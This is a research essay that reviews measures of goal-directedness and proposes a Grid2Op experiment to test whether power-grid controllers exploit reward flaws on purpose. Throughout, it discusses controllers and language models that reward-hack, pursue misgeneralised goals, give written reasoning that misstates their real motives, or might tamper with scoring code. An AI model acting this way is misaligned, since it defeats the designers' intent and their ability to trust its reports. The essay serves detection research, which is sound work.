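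In a simpler maze, Langosco and colleagues directly calculated the probability that a policy was an agent. It was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

A grid controller trained against the 2020 opponent could fail against a new one because it learned the wrong goal or because it lost its skill. A researcher could test which by using an opponent that ignores line loading when choosing its attacks. If the controller keeps finding new ways to load the decoy line, even though this lowers its score, it has probably learned the wrong goal. A controller that switches lines aimlessly has lost its skill. The 2020 competition could hardly have revealed this difference, because its final test used the same opponent as training.

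Langosco and colleagues distinguish a policy that has learned the wrong goal from a badly specified reward. Unwanted behaviour scores highly under a badly specified reward, whereas a policy with the wrong goal scores poorly in the new environment. The two can look the same until the payoff changes, because a decoy that raises the score before the change might come from a goal that lowers it afterwards.

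A controller's value estimates can be a poor guide to what it will do, so they may not reveal its goal. Many controllers trained with PPO, including those in CoinRun and several in Grid2Op, have one network that chooses actions and another that estimates how valuable each state is. Langosco and colleagues put a wall that the player could walk through at the end of the CoinRun level. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the player walked through the wall in all 114 cases.

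### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They object that the test by Orseau and colleagues relies only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look as though it were trying to stop the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

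In their example, a mouse can go left or right on ice, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. Trying to go left gives it a 30 per cent chance. If the odds change so that the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, these chances swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should start going left.

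The mouse has to be able to find out, for example through repeated trials. Most trained policies can't, because their networks stop changing after training. A frozen policy is therefore usually not an agent by this definition, though the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if someone turned the heater into a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

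Testing a frozen grid controller therefore takes two experiments, both with a changed payoff. In one, the researcher reruns the frozen controller. In the other, the researcher repeats the training. If only the retrained controller drops the decoy, training probably produced the behaviour because it was rewarded, without the frozen controller choosing it for that reason.

### Measuring goal-directedness

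MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a number instead of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is higher when the assumption that a system pursues a certain goal helps to predict its actions. For a policy π and a goal U:

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π*(action) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions))]

Here, π* models a system that pursues U with a given level of competence and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The calculation measures how well π* predicts the real actions at the best-fitting level of competence, then subtracts how well random guessing predicts them.

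Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, and guessing between the two directions gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. The same would be true of a grid controller trained with the sign of its reward reversed.

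MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares with a cliff and a goal. A policy's MEG fell as its actions became more random. The best policy's MEG also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success at an easy task is little evidence of goal-directedness. Calm Grid2Op scenarios would have the same problem, since many different actions would leave the grid equally safe.

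They prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. This matters for the decoy because a controller's MEG towards the choice of target falls to zero if the opponent stops responding to loading, even if the controller's behaviour stays the same. A researcher therefore has to compare the actions themselves before and after the change.

The other proof shows that when actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, they always look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. A topology action affects the score only through the state of the grid, so the actions will fit the hypothesis that the agent is aimed at this grid state at least as well as the hypothesis that it is aimed at this score. To separate the two hypotheses, the researcher has to change how the same grid state is scored.

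MEG would also be hard to calculate for a large grid. It requires running many policies, which Grid2Op allows, but the number of possible states and actions may make the calculation impractical.

### The tests applied to three controllers

The competition score does little to distinguish different kinds of controller. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports nearly equal scores on the 2022 environment for a greedy controller, which chooses by simulating the results of its actions, and the trained Senior controller, which relies on a learned policy. They averaged 37.91 and 37.13, respectively, with standard deviations of about 4.

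The table applies the tests to a do-nothing controller, a greedy controller that picks the action with the lowest simulated loading, and a frozen neural network without a simulator. None of the papers tested grid controllers, so these results are inferences from the definitions.

| Test | Do-nothing | Greedy simulator | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (Skalse and colleagues) | Can outscore a better controller | Can outscore a better controller | Can outscore a better controller |
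| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Device, unless "leave the grid alone" is a possible goal | Agent that wants low loading | Whichever description predicts it better |
| Goal misgeneralisation (Langosco and colleagues) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, as it has no learned goal | Possible |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Not an agent | Agent, for effects that its simulations include | Not an agent, unless training counts |
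| MEG towards the score (MacDermott and colleagues) | Can be high when acting would do harm | High when low loading and a high score coincide | High when the score predicts its actions, whatever the cause |

Kenton and colleagues' test is the most useful for detecting a goal-directed exploit because it requires the researcher to change the payoff. The researcher must also choose the right payoff to change. For example, the greedy simulator would respond to a change in the grid's physics but not to a change in the competition score, which it never calculates. If its designer made it choose actions by simulated reward instead, it would respond to a change in the reward at the next step.

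### Ability and the use of ability

More recent studies test language models, which can receive a goal in words. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure whether a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A grid controller that survives 600 steps has a goal-directedness of 0.5 if random actions would last 100 steps and the controller's performance on separate subtasks suggests that it could last 1,100. A weak controller can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

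Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were inaccurate. The researchers tested the model's measuring skill separately and used the results to estimate how tall a tower it could have built.

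Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little. Newer models may behave differently, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

A researcher could use the same approach on a controller that leaves a line overloaded. If the controller can relieve the line when that is its only task, it doesn't lack the basic skill. But it might still fail in a full scenario because it has trouble combining skills, so this result would weaken the case for weak control without proving that the exploit was deliberate.

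Everitt and colleagues also describe how psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions in people. In one method, instrumental devaluation, psychologists make a reward less desirable and check whether the person still works for it. Changing a controller's reward is much the same experiment. Everitt and colleagues warn that persistence is weaker evidence of goal-directed behavior, because a language model that keeps measuring a block may only be stuck in a loop.

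### Systematic and random errors

A controller that pursues an unintended goal should make similar errors each time, while a confused one may make different errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. It ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

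Suppose a controller faces the same emergency many times and can relieve the line (the correct action), load the decoy or switch an unrelated line. If it always loads the decoy, its error-incoherence is 0. If it chooses among the three at random, the squared-error version of the measure gives a bias² of 0.67 and a variance of 0.67, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors tended to become less consistent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy.

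If these results carry over to grid control, a language model that failed after a long series of switches would more likely be confused than steadily pursuing a hidden goal. But consistent errors can have innocent causes. A controller will make the same mistake every time if its shortlist lacks the right action, or if it involves no randomness and the researcher replays the same scenario. Low error-incoherence is therefore poor evidence of a steady goal, though high error-incoherence is some evidence against one.

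The method also needs a correct answer, but a grid emergency may have several good solutions. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which software tests each answer passed. A grid researcher could similarly record which lines stayed within their limits.

### What "deliberate" requires

For some purposes, motive doesn't matter. In a November 2025 web page on cheating by AI models, NIST, the US standards agency, treats a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood this, because the evaluation may then fail to measure what it should. By this standard, the L2RPN organisers could call the decoy an exploit without knowing why the controller used it.

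Calling the exploit deliberate is a stronger claim, and researchers disagree about how much it takes to justify such claims. The easiest requirement to test is sensitivity to payoff. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing for goal-directed influence by checking whether a system adapts when the consequences of its actions change. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour, without needing to find the goals inside it.

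Other researchers look for goals in a model's internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence. The study placed a language model in a two-dimensional grid world and examined its internal activity with *probes*, small programs designed to read information from that activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and plans for several steps ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. The study concludes that behaviour alone isn't enough to describe how a model pursues its goals.

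*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises behavioural tests for depending on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes for depending on how researchers interpret the internal states they find. The balloon experiment illustrates the first problem, since the verdict changed when the model allowed the triangle to switch goals.

An even stricter standard would require the controller to know that its designers would object. The standards differ most clearly on a greedy program that simulates a 2019-style reward and disconnects a useful line because the predicted reward is higher. The program is sensitive to payoff, since it stops at the next step if its designer changes the reward. It also stores the predicted reward as a number, which could count as an internal representation of its goal. But it has no information about what the organisers wanted, and most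 people would probably call the designer careless before they called the program deceitful.

A goal-directed exploit requires only that the choice depend on its effect on the score, so this program would qualify. That definition is the most practical for grid controllers, because the typical competition controller sees only the state of the grid and cannot represent the organisers' intentions. Under this definition, a goal-directed exploit need not be dishonest. The stricter standard makes more sense for a language model, which could read the rules and work out their purpose.

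### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. For a grid controller, this text could fill some of the gaps in a saved episode, because a list of switching actions doesn't record the model's reasoning. The text might show that the model considered a harmless way to relieve a line, rejected it, and loaded the line to attract the opponent. It might even show that the model expected the organisers to disapprove.

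But the model's text may not accurately explain why the model acted. A model might mention the score only because its instructions did, or leave out a consideration that affected its choice. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does.

Experiments with language models give more specific reasons for caution about using a model's reasoning as evidence. Everitt and colleagues tried to include reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's responses. A grid controller with the same fault might justify a switching action with a simulation result that Grid2Op never returned. Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample, so one sample of reasoning may not represent what a model usually does.

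Reasoning seems to affect what happens inside a model. In the grid-world study, it shifted the model's internal information from being about its surroundings towards being about its next action. This doesn't show that the model's stated reasons are its real ones.

Researchers can test a model's written explanation by using it to predict what the model will do. If a model writes that it is loading a line because the opponent prefers loaded lines, it should stop when it learns that the opponent no longer prefers them. If it carries on and gives a new reason, the original explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

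### Language models as grid controllers

There appears to be no published test of a language-model controller in Grid2Op, though one may exist. Work on language models for power grids has mostly developed separately from the competitions. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes the use of such models in power-system operations as at an early stage, and its own system runs studies of new grid connections.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) is closer to the competition task. It combines language models with numerical solvers to fix violations of a grid's limits by changing the topology, scheduling batteries and adjusting demand, using as few actions as possible. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that most demonstrations in this field use simplified cases, while real grid studies involve large networks and strict procedures. Success in a demonstration may therefore be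 weak evidence that a language model could handle a week of L2RPN.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o to find and repair faults in pandapower, Grid2Op's default solver. In one example, the agent disconnects a line and a power-flow calculation finds excessive voltage at two points. The agent then reduces the generator settings, and the next calculation finds no violations. An investigator would want this kind of log because it contains the model's stated reason for the repair and the result of each calculation, so they can check whether the reason matches what the simulator returned.

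## How could the test be run in Grid2Op, and what would it leave undecided?

Grid2Op keeps the reward separate from the simulated grid, so a researcher can change a controller's reward without changing the physics. This ability is most of what a test for a goal-directed exploit needs. The test described here is a proposal, and its results are predictions or worked examples.

Published experiments cover parts of this test. Omnes and colleagues switched off the opponent for trained controllers, and van der Sar and colleagues changed the loading at which finished controllers become active, but neither study changed the reward. Zetto and colleagues retrained one type of controller under six rewards on the same grid, but they compared survival and did not plant an exploit to see whether it appeared only when it was rewarded. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a video game, CoinRun,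 by moving the rewarded coin. Someone may well have run a closer experiment on a power grid.

### One reward with an adjustable term

The test plants the idle-line exploit from the 2019 score. Suppose that of two parallel lines, the weaker has a loading of 0.8 and the stronger 0.2. Opening (disconnecting) the weaker line raises the stronger line's loading to 0.4. Whether this raises the score depends only on the credit for the open line.

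| Condition | Points with both lines closed | Points with the weaker line open | Gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open line earns a full point | 1.32 | 1.84 | +0.52 |
| Open line earns nothing | 1.32 | 0.84 | −0.48 |

The currents, losses and risks are the same in both conditions, and only the incentive reverses.

Grid2Op's version of the 2019 reward is already higher when the line is open, and so is `LinesCapacityReward`. A ready-made reward without this property is harder to find. The closest is the one Marchesini and colleagues use in the RL2Grid benchmark, which applies a fixed penalty for each disconnected line.

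It would be cleaner to write one new reward and use it in both conditions. According to Grid2Op's *Reward* documentation page, a custom reward needs only one function, and the researcher can pass it settings. Here the settings would be the target line's number and the credit, c, that the line earns when open. Each connected line would earn 1 − ρ² up to its limit, and every other open line would earn nothing. Setting c to 1 or 0 gives the two conditions, and a maintenance outage on any other line would earn the same in both. The reward's stated minimum and maximum should also stay the same, in case a learning program uses them to rescale the reward.

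Values of c between 0 and 1 are useful too. Opening the line gives the higher reward whenever 0.84 + c exceeds 1.32, so a controller that maximises this reward should change its behaviour at c = 0.48.

The lines don't have to be parallel. As long as nothing is overloaded, opening a line for full credit raises the score if the line's own ρ² is greater than the total rise in ρ² on the lines that take over its current. In the example, 0.64 is greater than 0.12. Without credit, the change in score is one point lower, so opening a line that would gain between 0 and 1 with credit lowers the score instead. A researcher could look for such lines by simulating the loss of each line at a few hundred quiet moments. If the grid has none, the researcher could set a lower thermal limit on the target line in Grid2Op, which raises its ρ.

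The test should count only openings at quiet moments, when leaving both lines closed would not cause an overload within the next hour. When the total current on the pair is about to rise from 80 to 110, opening the weaker line is good operation, but the reward without credit is 0.92 for leaving both lines closed and 0.70 for opening the weaker one. A difference between the conditions at that moment might come from bad control in the condition without credit rather than an exploit in the condition with it. Such moments are easy to exclude because the researcher has the complete time series.

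### Measuring skill without an exploit

Before any of this, the researcher should run the controller on scenarios in which open lines earn no credit and no opponent attacks, and record how long it keeps the grid running and how often it relieves an overload.

The controller also has to be able to close the target line. Grid2Op can start a scenario from a chosen arrangement, which has always been legal since version 1.10.2, so the researcher can begin some scenarios with the target open and everything else normal. A controller that leaves the line open when nothing rewards this may be unable to close it. If it later leaves the line open when doing so earns credit, that is very little evidence of a deliberate exploit.

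It makes sense to start with the 14-substation grid, because controllers on the larger grids would mostly be weak. Even on the small grid, the researcher should check which actions are available. The easiest level that Marchesini and colleagues provide keeps only 50 of the 209 topology actions, and their selection may have removed the switch that the test depends on.

### Matched runs and controls

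Grid2Op can reset an environment with a fixed random seed and a numbered time series, so the same day can run twice with the same demand, generation and maintenance. Other reset options set the starting step and the maximum length. A reasonable design would have 24 pairs of runs, to match the number of test scenarios in 2020, with each run lasting one day, or 288 steps.

The two runs in a pair stay matched only until the controller acts differently in them. Line loadings then differ, and an opponent that prefers loaded lines might attack different lines in each run, so the opponent should stay off. For each run, the researcher records whether the controller opens the target at a quiet moment and leaves it open for at least an hour. The researcher has to fix the definition of this outcome before the first run.

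A third condition moves the credit to another line, B, in a different part of the grid. These are the predicted results for five kinds of controller:

| Controller | Line A pays | No line pays | Line B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | Opens neither | Opens neither | Opens neither |
| Random, with the same seed | Same actions | Same actions | Same actions |
| Greedy, by simulated reward | Opens A | Opens neither | Opens B |
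| Network trained while A paid, then frozen | Opens A | Opens A | Opens A |
| Network retrained under each reward | Opens A | Opens neither | Opens B |

Moving the credit from line A to line B guards against a coincidence. Opening A might be useful for some reason the researcher missed. A controller that opens A for that reason would keep opening it after the move.

The do-nothing and random controllers are negative controls. Neither uses the reward, so with the same seed each must behave identically in all three conditions. If any two runs of the same controller with the same seed differ, the setup has a fault, such as different random numbers in the two runs.

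The greedy controller is the positive control. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* gives example code for a controller that simulates each action on a list and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. The code needs small repairs before it will run (the function receives `observation` but refers to it as `obs`). If this controller fails to open the line when doing so would increase the reward, the experiment isn't ready. The action that opens the line may be missing from the list or forbidden by a waiting time, or another action may bring more reward.

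This part of the test takes little compute. Trying 209 actions at every step of 24 pairs requires about 2.9 million calculations, which would take under an hour and a half at the 618 steps per second that the organisers reported for LightSim2Grid on the larger 2020 grid.

As a second check, a researcher can change only the reward that Grid2Op's simulate function predicts, which by default matches the reward the environment gives. If the prediction wrongly includes credit for the open line, the greedy controller should open it and lose 0.48 points per step. If the prediction omits a real gain from opening the line, the greedy controller should leave it closed. A controller that learns from the rewards it actually receives should eventually keep the line closed in the first case and open it in the second.

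### Why a trained network needs retraining

A planner such as the greedy controller recalculates the reward before each action, so it can respond to a new reward at the next step. A frozen network usually can't, because trained networks tend not to use the reward as an input, even though Grid2Op passes the latest reward to the controller along with the observation, as the example code shows. The inputs that Marchesini and colleagues describe include generation, demand, line loading and waiting times, but no reward. Such a network would receive the same inputs in every condition and choose the same actions, so its pairs would all agree, as the do-nothing controller's do.

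The researcher therefore has to train separate networks under each reward, which is the slow part of the test. Marchesini and colleagues trained each method five times, with a limit of 48 hours per run. Five runs under each of three rewards (one that rewards A, one that rewards B and one that rewards neither) would take up to 720 hours, or 30 days on one machine, for a single learning method.

Even then, a difference between the networks would show only that training responds to the payoff, and the behaviour could still be a habit.

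As a compromise, the researcher could give the network the value of c as an extra input, then test one frozen network under both conditions, with the input indicating which applied. If the network trained only with c at 0 and 1, the researcher could also test it on values in between. A network that had learned a separate response for each value might switch between them anywhere, while one that weighed the gain should switch near 0.48. The switching point should also move with the current. If the two lines carry half as much, opening the weaker one is worthwhile only when c is above 0.87. If the network followed this shift without having trained on it, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as two learned responses, although it might still have interpolated well by luck.

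### Adding a price in grid security

Opening the line counts as an exploit only if it doesn't benefit the grid. In the example, opening it doubles the energy losses and removes a backup connection, and the experiment should measure both effects.

LightSim2Grid's `N1ContingencyReward` looks suitable for the second, but it would not reflect the damage in the original example. According to LightSim2Grid's *Custom Rewards (doc in progress)*, it uses the number of "unsafe" contingencies, meaning single failures that the grid could not safely withstand. Losing the stronger line overloads the weaker line if the weaker line is closed, and cuts the connection if the weaker line is open. Cutting the connection is much worse, but either result counts as one unsafe failure.

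Halving the current fixes this:

| Measure, at half the current | Both lines closed | Weaker line open |
|---|---|---|
| Points if the open line earns credit | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Points if it does not | 1.83 | 0.96 |
| Result of losing the stronger line | Weaker line at 0.8 | No connection |
| Unsafe single failures | 0 | 1 |

A controller that opens the line now gives up its only backup for 0.13 points per step.

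Grid2Op can calculate several rewards at once, so the researcher can record this count at every step without letting it influence the controller. It would also be useful to log `N1Reward`, which gives some indication of severity by measuring the highest flow on any line after a chosen line is lost. As the documentation describes it, a higher value is worse for the grid, so the controller should not maximise it.

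A further version would include the penalty in the reward itself, subtracting k points per step for every unsafe failure in both conditions. A controller that acts on the total reward should stop opening the line once k exceeds 0.13. If it still opens the line at k = 0.5, it is losing points, which suggests a habit or some other goal.

### Recording simulations

The best available evidence about a planner is the list of actions it simulated and rejected, which a saved episode doesn't include. If the record shows that the planner predicted 1.32 points for leaving the lines closed and 1.84 for opening one, and then opened one, the predicted reward clearly influenced its choice.

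Grid2Op counts simulate calls, but the count doesn't show which actions the controller tried, and the environment's description lists a log of events as "currently not implemented". A researcher would therefore have to write a small wrapper that stores each simulated action with its predicted reward and line loadings.

The wrapper also has to cover the other ways of looking ahead. Grid2Op offers forecast environments, which a controller can play through for several steps, and a separate simulator that works with any demand and generation the controller supplies. According to Grid2Op's *Simulator*, this simulator ignores waiting times and never disconnects overloaded lines. A controller that relied on it might overload a line because its predictions wrongly showed the line staying in service. This would be a modelling mistake, which only a record of the predictions would reveal.

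| Need | Already available | Still to build |
|---|---|---|
| Matched runs | Fixed seeds, numbered time series, chosen starting state | A check that paired runs agree until the first different action |
| A reversible payoff | Custom rewards; a separate reward for forecasts | A reward that credits one named open line |
| A price in security | `N1Reward` and `N1ContingencyReward` | A measure that separates an overload from a lost connection |
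| A positive control | Example planners | Minor repairs to the code |
| A record of simulations | Call counts and limits | A log of simulated actions and predictions |
| A network that knows the rule | Custom training programs | An extra input for the value of c |

### What 24 pairs can show

Suppose a controller opens the target only when it pays in 8 of the 24 pairs, and only when it doesn't pay in 1. In the other 15 pairs it does the same thing in both conditions. Those 15 pairs give no information about the direction of the effect, so the exact paired test (McNemar's test) uses the remaining 9. If the payoff made no difference, each of the 9 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 9 ways to get eight heads and 1 way to get nine, out of 2⁹ possible results. Doubling covers equally uneven splits in the other direction:

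p = 2 × (9 + 1) ÷ 512 = 0.039

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only just.

| Opens only when it pays | Opens only when it doesn't pay | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.001 |

A different result in one scenario is enough to push the original figure above 0.05. The test can't reach that threshold with fewer than six disagreeing pairs, even if they all differ in the same direction. The last row has the same proportions as the first but comes from 48 pairs.

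Even if the true rates were exactly 8 and 1 in 24, a new experiment with 24 pairs would reach the threshold only about 58 per cent of the time. The chance would be 13 per cent with 12 pairs and above 90 per cent with 48. Simulating more days takes little computation for a planner, so there is no good reason to stop at 24 pairs.

For trained networks, more scenarios don't solve the problem. If the researcher trains one network under each reward and gets the same 8 to 1 result, that shows these two networks behave differently, but two networks trained under the same reward from different random starting points might differ just as much. To learn about the reward, the researcher has to compare several training runs under each reward and count each run once, however many scenarios it includes. The smallest p-value an exact two-sided comparison can give is 0.10 (2 ÷ 20) with three runs per reward,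 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five. Pooling five runs of 24 scenarios into "120 results" would make the evidence look far stronger than it is, since one unusual network could account for most of the difference.

Testing several lines or controllers weakens the result further. Ten independent tests at 0.05 have up to a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with two tests the threshold falls to 0.025 and the earlier result of 0.039 no longer passes. The researcher should name one main comparison in advance, and choose the target line using scenarios that are not in the test.

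### Objections to the design

The greedy controller passes every part of the main test, although it is only a short loop that picks the largest number. A pass therefore can't support a claim about intent, and anyone who thinks a deliberate exploit requires intent will find the result absurd.

Harder versions would at least separate the greedy controller from more capable ones. Suppose the open line earns credit only after it has been open for 12 steps. Opening it would lose 12 × 0.48 = 5.76 points over those steps and then gain 0.52 per step, so the controller would come out ahead after 24 steps, or two hours. A controller that looks one step ahead would never open the line. One that does has either planned further or learned from experience that waiting raises the score. For a language model, the researcher could also add a written rule that forbids opening lines for points, while leaving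 the credit in place. If the model understood the rule and opened the line for points anyway, that would come closer to what most people mean by a deliberate exploit.

Another objection is that a researcher who rewards a controller for an open line is at fault when the controller opens it. This is fair, and it applies to any badly specified reward. The security measurements matter because they show that the behaviour harms the grid regardless of how it is rewarded, though they don't show that the controller is to blame.

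A good controller will also fail infeasible scenarios, which makes it look incompetent in the skill test. Removing those scenarios reduces statistical power. If 9 of the 24 had to be removed, the same number that no one completed on the 2020 robustness track, the same proportions would leave about 5 pairs in one direction and 0 or 1 in the other, with a p-value of 0.063 or 0.219. Using one-day runs from quiet starting points avoids much of this problem. The researcher should still exclude scenarios before seeing the results, and exclude them from both conditions. It is also hard to prove that a scenario is infeasible, because a long search that finds no solution may have missed one.

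Hand-written rules could hide the exploit completely. In the two-line example the busiest line is at 80 per cent, so a controller with RL2Grid's idle rule would never open the target line, whatever its network had learned. A rule that reconnects lines automatically would close the target again as soon as the waiting time ended. In either case, the rules would be the reason the test found no exploit.

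Removing the rules might make a controller that depends on them, as DQN did in RL2Grid, fail the skill test. The researcher could instead leave the rules on and record what the neural network would have done at quiet moments. But a network trained with the idle rule has had no training at quiet moments, so its choices there may be close to meaningless. The best option is probably to train with the rules off from the start, on a grid small enough for the controller to manage without them.

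The hardest objection to answer is that a planted exploit may not resemble a natural one. Opening this line takes one action, is rewarded immediately, and has an effect that the forecast shows. The decoy line of 2020 would have benefited a controller only through attacks that the forecasts leave out, and the timed blackout of 2021 would have required a controller to judge its own chances of survival. A controller that ignores the planted exploit might still find one of these, or the reverse. The planted exploit does have some basis in Grid2Op, whose version of the 2019 reward contains the same gap. Researchers could train controllers on that reward unchanged and see whether any find the gap. This would be more natural but would give less control over where the exploit appears.

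### What the simulator leaves out

Opening a line has fewer consequences in Grid2Op than on a real grid. The simulator calculates one settled state for each five-minute step, and Lerousseau built the 2019 platform on the assumption that the grid reaches this state instantly. Real grids pass through a transition first, and *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) treats the move from one topology to another as a separate problem. It also distinguishes steady-state control from switching that stabilises a grid during a disturbance, and Grid2Op can't represent the latter. An exploit that appears to do little harm in the simulator might therefore be dangerous in practice, and the security measurements above would understate that danger.

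Switching also causes wear. Han and colleagues write that circuit breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, while Marchesini and colleagues say it is uncertain and debated how often operators can safely switch each component. With a three-step waiting time, a controller could switch the same line every four steps, which is 504 times a week, or about 26,000 times a year. The 2020 score did not directly discourage such frequent switching.

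Protection is also simpler in the simulator, where a short overload has no consequences. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, and suggest adding a penalty for unaddressed overloads. A controller that regularly relies on short overloads may be exploiting a feature that exists only in the simulator. Marchesini and colleagues also note that operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar, so a dispatcher could not use some of the arrangements a controller finds.

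The time series are realistic but synthetic. Both conditions use the same data, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it does limit how far the result generalizes. A controller might learn a regularity of the program that generates the data, and its skill or its exploit could disappear with real demand. The small size of the test grid also limits the result. The proposed test has 14 substations and 20 lines, while Lerousseau gives more than 6,500 nodes and about 10,000 branches for the French grid.

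Finally, the test cannot show whether a controller would tamper with its score, because a controller acts only on lines, substations, generators and batteries, and none of these actions reaches the program that calculates the score. In the competitions, participants could change their own training reward, but the organisers reserved the name `__score` for theirs, and according to a warning in Grid2Op, their scoring function erases any attempt to modify it. A neural network that picks from a list of switching actions has no way to tamper with its score, so its failure to do so is no evidence of what it would do if it could. The submitted program might be able to, because it runs as ordinary code, and CodaLab's rules had to forbid changes to the environment. To study tampering, a researcher would have to give a controller access to an isolated copy of the scoring program and record what it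 did there. The controller would most likely be a language model that can write and run code.
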